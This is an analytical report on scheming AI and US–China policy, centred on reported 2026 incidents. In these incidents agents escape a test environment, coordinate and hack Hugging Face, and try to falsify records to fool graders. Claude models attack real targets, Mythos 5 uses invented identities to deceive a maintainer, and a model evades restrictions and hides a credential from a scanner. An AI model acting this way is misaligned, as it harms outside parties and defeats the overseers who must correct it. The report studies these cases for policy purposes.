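# How the United States, China and other governments would respond to evidence that an AI model is scheming

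## What is a scheming warning shot, and what could governments do about one?

Researchers say an AI model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Laboratory tests have found early forms of scheming in models from several companies. The most capable models come from the United States and China, whose governments compete to lead in AI. If clear evidence of scheming emerged in either country, each government would have to decide how to respond and whether to trust the other's account. Other governments, several of which run institutes that test advanced models, would face the same decisions with less power over the result.

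### Four terms

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, counts a model as scheming only if its goals differ from what its developers or users want and it conceals something from human oversight. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers his tracks, so that he appears both law-abiding and better at the job than an honest colleague. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes a laboratory case that meets both conditions. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what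 they had done.

Misaligned actions are a broader category than scheming. They include anything a model does against its developer's or user's wishes, whether or not it hides the action. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody intended the threat, but the chatbot made it openly. Developers can try to correct an action like that because they can see it, whereas scheming is harder to deal with because the model hides what it is doing.

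Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keep running there after the developer shuts down the original. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires a system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. Scheming is evidence about the first two. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

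A warning shot is an event or finding that shows a danger is real before it causes a catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calling the incident a warning shot. It also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take them as signs that the models are powerful.

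That split illustrates the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, a sceptic can always dismiss the event as a bug that somebody patched. Gwern infers that there will be no warning shots at all, which goes too far. Some events do limited but real harm, and people who agree beforehand on what would change their minds have less room to explain a finding away. But the objection holds for governments that have made no such agreement.

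### Why scheming makes an awkward warning

People with no reason to hide a danger can often detect it. Foreign instruments, for example, pick up fallout that drifts across borders after a nuclear test. Scheming, however, happens inside a product that its owner wants to sell, and the owner holds the model, the test results and the records of what the model did. The owner may have an interest in keeping quiet about a defect or, as Thickstun suggested, in dramatising the power of its system. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, laboratories tend to respond to unrequested behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without working out what went wrong. A company that does this with a scheming model may erase the best evidence that it schemed.

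Scheming may also do no visible harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event has to be likely, and has to happen early enough for a response. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it. A workable policy must also be ready. The analysis applies these conditions to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will draw an adequate response.

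Scheming would be easier to attribute to AI than those cases, because the model itself would have misbehaved, whereas investigators might never establish that AI helped to design a virus. It would also be more likely to provoke hostility towards AI, since a model that deceives its owner makes the technology less appealing, while a better drone makes generals want more of it. But scheming would have less visceral impact. The evidence may be a few lines in a log file, and after years of published experiments the news may not surprise anybody. Scheming could also revive enthusiasm for AI if companies and ministries conclude that they need stronger AI to monitor the AI they have.

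The greatest difficulty is that a scheming model may behave well when people test it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The trained models also became better at recognising tests. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and fell when they inserted such thoughts. So a model that passes a test may have stopped scheming or learned when to hide it, and its behaviour in the test does not show which. OpenAI says many faults fade as models improve, but it expects stronger models to be better at scheming. A developer's assurance that it has fixed the problem is therefore weak evidence that it has.

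Positive results are also open to dispute. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a set of proposals for American defence and intelligence agencies, treats the ability to scheme as a first, incomplete warning sign. A model can't scheme without that ability, but a test that shows the ability may not show any inclination to use it. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, critics of the early experiments complained that some prompts practically invited the model to play a villain.

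Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" across AI policy. Governments that act early may entrench useless rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When the concern is scheming, conclusive data might never come, because the model being studied may be distorting the evidence.

### From a finding to an international response

Six things have to happen before evidence of scheming in one country leads to joint restraint, meaning that two or more states limit AI development or release together.

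1. Someone detects the scheming. This could be the developer, a government testing body or an outside researcher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour from transcripts that users had posted online, and noted that nobody monitors such incidents across all models.
2. The finder tells its government. The European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident; Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes.
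3. That government believes the finding and judges it serious.
4. A second government learns of the finding and believes it too. It has to rule out error, and also the possibility that its rival is exaggerating in order to slow it down. The incident channel, a direct line for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, could carry the message but cannot by itself make it credible.
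5. Both governments prefer restraint to racing, given what they now believe.
6. Both can keep to it, which means that each can check on the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubt that ordinary arms control can do this for AI. Civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

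The process stops if any step fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 70% a step, it is about 12%. Doubling the chance of success at the weakest step doubles the overall chance, while improving a step that already works well adds little.

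The chain can be shorter than this. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly, so foreign governments could read about it in the newspapers. A mistaken report of scheming would also have the same effects as a true one if everybody believed it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

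### Six possible outcomes

Joint restraint is only one of the places where events could end up.

| Outcome | What happens after the finding |
|---|---|
| Joint restraint | Two or more states limit AI development or release together, by treaty, informal understanding or parallel steps |
| One-sided restraint | One state or its companies slow down while the rival does not |
| Continued racing | Both sides carry on at the same pace or faster |
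| Secrecy | The developer or its government keeps the finding from the public and from other states |
| State takeover | A government takes ownership of its AI developers, or directs them through contracts, security rules and emergency powers |
| Sabotage of the rival | One state attacks or covertly disrupts the other's AI development |

Several of these outcomes can happen together. A government might take over its AI developers to pause them or to race harder, and it could do either in secret. Where the chain breaks affects which outcomes are likely. If whoever finds the evidence never tells their government, the evidence stays secret by default. If the first government is convinced and the second is not, the first must choose between slowing down alone and continuing to race with a model it distrusts.

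In the same collection, Sarah Kreps makes a serious case for continued racing. She argues that the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before anyone has artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks), when states misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Evidence of scheming would strengthen Brundage's side, because if developers skip safety work on a scheming model, it is hard to check later what they missed.

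Sabotage is usually discussed as a response to the fear that a rival will win. Mueller observes that this fear could prompt a preventive attack, and that cyberattacks or covert sabotage may be hard to trace, which weakens threats to retaliate. Scheming would add another motive, the fear that the rival will lose control of its own AI.

### The two competitors in late 2026

American companies have the leading AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that puts releases from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, ranked first with 368 points. The best Chinese model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.

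Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its maker has published the numerical parameters, or weights, that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough computers can run it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leader's pace. The lag varies by skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. All these figures exclude models that companies have not released.

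If a Chinese open-weight model were found to be scheming, foreign researchers could test it themselves, which would make the fourth step in the chain much easier. But restraint would be harder, because no government can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded. The company behind a closed American model could withdraw it in an afternoon, but Beijing would have to take the evidence largely on trust.

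China trails the United States by more in computing capacity than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The underlying constraint is chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia, and they blame American export controls for much of the difficulty in catching up. The gap is smaller in buildings and power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres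 of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026.

The lag in months is a poor guide to how much ground the United States would lose by holding back, however. The researchers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The homegrown part would keep advancing during an American pause, while the derived part would have fewer new American models to learn from. How risky one-sided restraint looks to Washington therefore depends on the size of each part, which is much harder to measure than the lag.

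## What evidence of misbehaving models do governments already have?

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence of scheming came from experiments such as the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The experiments used artificial scenarios and harmed no outsiders. In July and August 2026, two American companies and a British government institute reported that models had attacked real organisations and people. Nearly all the attacks happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, with the usual safety filters switched off or weakened.

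### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Both were working through ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove it got in.

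OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had launched many copies of the models at once, and each copy, or agent, was supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet. They shared what they learned, divided up the work and attacked Hugging Face in search of material about the test. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review that OpenAI allowed, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

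The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may have no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the flag because they had worked out how to generate it. But they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that similar probing had become more common during a training run behind the prototype, and that the training had reinforced it.

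Some agents called the hacking unethical and left. One agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then resumed when another posted a message telling it to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company's first disclosure, describes a different model, which was designed to work alone for long periods and which staff were using inside the company. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions and posted there. On another task, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user that it was doing so.

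OpenAI staff noticed these actions, paused access, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no dates for the two episodes, so outsiders can't tell how long they went unnoticed. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it.

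### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, involving six runs. Each time, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

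The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library for programmers. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's systems. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

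In July Anthropic saw no sign of any model pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In September it revised that reading and reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Its first search had missed the attack. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

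Anthropic revised its account of the model's motive, writing that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points inside the original transcript and added evidence that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when that could do harm. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

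### A British test deceives a real programmer

While Anthropic was searching its records, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had an incident too. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of the test environment.

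In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI concluded that the model did this to finish its task, and that nobody had instructed it to deceive.

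OpenAI (2026) added that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI also reported that in a separate test, run by Irregular, its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. So Irregular had mistakenly given both developers' models internet access.

AISI then examined whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken its victim for a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before the attack, using a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

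With about four additions, the model usually answered the researchers' direct questions by saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested showed some version of this mismatch between their answers and their actions.

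Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the justifications that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the replays are weaker evidence because they really were simulations. A model that called its surroundings simulated was right, so its conduct there is a less certain guide to what it would do to a real person.

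### How long nobody noticed

| Incident | Began | Noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | Anthropic, in a second search of its records |
| Three other Claude incidents | April (the earliest) | 24 July | Anthropic, in its first search |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | 12 May | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring |
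| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | by 13 July | Hugging Face |
| Agents in the British test target real people | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |

Hugging Face and AISI noticed within about three days because they were watching live systems, while the developers took two to seven months. Anthropic had to tell the organisations that its models had attacked them, and the two it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything.

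OpenAI's delay is more troubling than a failure to look, because one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. Nobody with the authority to act understood what the team had seen for about seven weeks. The managers who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know about it. They rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the agents' message board, and the agents set up another within hours. OpenAI says that monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it was not doing in these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

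### Was any of this scheming?

Scheming requires both an unintended aim and concealment. The usual defence of the models' aims is that they were merely too eager to finish what people had asked them to do. This fits Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it took to be its assigned target, but it fits the Hugging Face case badly. OpenAI had asked for a break-in by a particular route, and the agents sought a passing grade by any route. Many kept going when they already held the flag, because they were trying to satisfy a grader they had imagined. Aiming for the grade and aiming to do the task lead to the same behaviour until the task becomes impossible.

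An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests how a model could acquire such an aim. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with the process that scored it. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. Anthropic cautions that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment, but the experiment suggests that "too eager" is an incomplete description, because the model had learned to pursue a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended.

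The evidence on concealment is thinner. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential but announced that it was doing so. Mythos 5 deceived a programmer in the British test, which is serious, but the programmer was an outsider, and AISI could still read the model's written reasoning, including its thoughts about disguise. The agents at OpenAI came closer to scheming. METR found that many of them looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But developers supervise models partly through automated scorers, so this counts as a partial case of scheming.

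In Anthropic's September analysis, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm from its attack when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model's internal activity also weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than they should have been. Neither result shows a plan to deceive Anthropic. But the first shows that a model's account of itself can depend on who it is told will see the answer, so asking a model about its motives may not be enough to establish them.

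Belief in a simulation is a weaker excuse for a model's misbehaviour than it first seemed. In July, Anthropic presented the research model that stopped when it recognised a real target as a case of honest error. But when Anthropic reran the transcript, the model went on attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The reruns of Mythos 5 at Anthropic and AISI also support this view, since better information changed what the model said much more than what it did.

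### Warning shot or wishful genie?

OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", meaning that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not.

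Others describe similar facts without suggesting rebellion. Despite its title, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) describes the conduct as "genie behavior", after the folk-tale genie that grants a wish to the letter, ignores what the wisher would obviously have wanted, and has no designs of its own. Since September, Anthropic has taken a slightly harsher position, calling the incidents serious misalignment, more severe than anything it had previously reported but not a new kind.

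These positions conflict less than they seem to. An event can be a warning shot without being a case of scheming, and a reckless model that can break into dozens of servers is dangerous even if it hides nothing. The main disagreement is about whether familiar remedies will keep working. Some evidence is encouraging. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

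Thirty per cent is still a lot, though, and both results come from tests. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better in their replays than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. As in the OpenAI–Apollo tests, a falling rate of misconduct does not by itself show that the problem is going away.

### What a sceptical official could conclude

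An official in Washington, Beijing or London who distrusts AI companies could still accept that these events took place. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A government institute recorded the British case. OpenAI also accepted delays that cost it time and money. It locked away the prototype, paused training of models it intended to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and, in late September, scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Thickstun's point that dangerous models attract publicity may explain some of the language in the announcements, but it does not explain the delays well.

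The official could also conclude that the harm reaches people who had no part in the tests. The Australian government has a direct interest because OpenAI got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service.

The official could not work out how often this happens in general. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs of the British test, about one in five. The difference is probably due to the conditions. AISI gave its agents an open internet connection and a very hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, where filters are on and few people ask a model to hack anything. OpenAI's long-running model also took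 unwanted actions during limited use inside the company, so the ordinary rate may not be zero.

The official also could not conclude that other developers' models behave better. All the models in these cases came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the cases were discovered because one disclosure led another company to search its files. Other companies or countries may have nothing to report because they have not searched.

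Hidden goals are the hardest thing to infer. Anthropic looked for them and found none, which is evidence against them, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a review would find such a goal half the time. A clean review should then lower the estimate only to about 2.6%. There are reasons to doubt that reviews find hidden goals much more often than that. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that involved no concealment. When it later tried new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they failed to flag it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. An official who demands proof of a hidden goal before acting is therefore relying on tools that have already been misled by a model without one.

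## What did Washington and Beijing do after the 2026 incidents?

Two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The meetings produced a regular dialogue, a promise of a direct line for AI incidents and general statements about human control. The two leaders accepted no limits on what companies in either country may build or release. Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the third meeting.

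### The May agreement

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to a Fudan University commentary (2026). On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. In the remarks reported in state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting the technology and governing it better, and did not name a particular danger.

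The summit left much vague. Both governments said they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. The agreement on AI was also vague, because it committed the governments to talks but not to any result. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gave officials a deadline of sorts by announcing that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn.

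Trade negotiators took over the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Diplomats and science officials had run an earlier round after a 2023 summit near San Francisco. Scholars at Fudan University considered the change practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. They expected the new talks to focus more on export controls and the governance of models. Under this arrangement, somebody senior would always be available to discuss AI risk. But the same talks also covered tariffs and chips, so either side could hold back on one issue to gain on another.

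On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's arrival. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeated the story that afternoon and described the subject as the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions of the race. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same day, so officials must have begun planning the talks before the disclosure.

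### A slowdown at the companies, and a "hoax"

In September the heads of the two companies behind most of the summer's incidents said they would slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also scaled back development and wrote that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both statements and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who thought the company was taking reckless risks. A senior safety researcher who remained at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

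The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The same month he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow. He agreed with Amodei that losing the lead to China would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the models themselves were dangerous enough to justify slowing down somewhat.

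Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, took the incidents more seriously than the president did. He met his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, on 20 September and afterwards gave an interview to CNBC. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report on the interview, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said he wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main AI risks. He listed runaway agents first, followed by non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. But he also said that OpenAI's managers, not a group of agents, were responsible for what happened at Hugging Face, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

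Bessent thus accepted OpenAI's description of the break-in. But if bad management caused it, the remedy is to hold the company to account, and China need not do anything. A government that blames bad management can fully believe a warning and still see no reason for joint restraint.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. ABC News reports that he said in his opening remarks that the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". According to the Chinese account, summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he also told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

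*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the list of results from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and set up the incident channel. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

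On 28 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the dialogue was part of the existing trade consultations and was led by He and Bessent, according to *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said the two men had already held the first session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, which was before the presidents announced the dialogue.

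Most observers judged the result modest but useful. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the personal warmth between the two leaders. The purpose of the AI dialogue remained unclear, however. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the new channel.

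### The Shenzhen meeting

Before the third summit, Bessent described a more concrete agenda. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Because evidence of scheming depends heavily on how people test a model, a shared understanding of test methods would be more useful than another general statement about risk.

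The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They produced a general statement, but not a joint one. Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two positions could be consistent if the guardrails were very weak.

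On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes; AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions"; and nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. If a general approved an offensive and an AI system then picked each target by itself, that would break the first promise but not the last. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

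A rule that a person must approve a strike would also do little about scheming. It limits how armies use AI, but not how capable or deceptive a model may become before an army buys it. A person who approves a strike on the advice of a scheming model still satisfies the rule.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, and on 10 November he said the summit would "advance" the dialogue. Neither his remarks on 20 November nor the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting describes a separate session. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its photo caption still gave November as the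 date of the next dialogue and did not say that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly in the last week of the month, treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or delayed the session.

### Two accounts of the same understandings

The governments published separate texts, and the differences between them show how little they had fixed in common.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
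|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology (September) | "Super intelligence", a term that the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose of the dialogue (September) | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November (Foreign Ministry); before the end of November (Commerce Ministry) |
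| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | "Minimum guardrails", with no definition | No mention |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Human involvement in military decisions | AI in general must always remain under human control |

Washington and Beijing agree about the dialogue and the channel, which is the best evidence that both exist as commitments. They differ on the technology's name. The White House announced that both sides would call it super intelligence, but Beijing went on calling it AI. The dispute is trivial, but it is a small test of how far one government's report of a shared agreement can be trusted.

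The difference between the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen matters more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It omits both the guardrails and the military understanding, though it mentions telecommunications fraud. Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have presented a polite exchange as an agreement. Either way, a Chinese general could not look up what, if anything, Xi had promised.

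### Chips and copying

Washington moved to slow Chinese AI while Trump and Xi were talking. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not legally import. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need licences for such chips if a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

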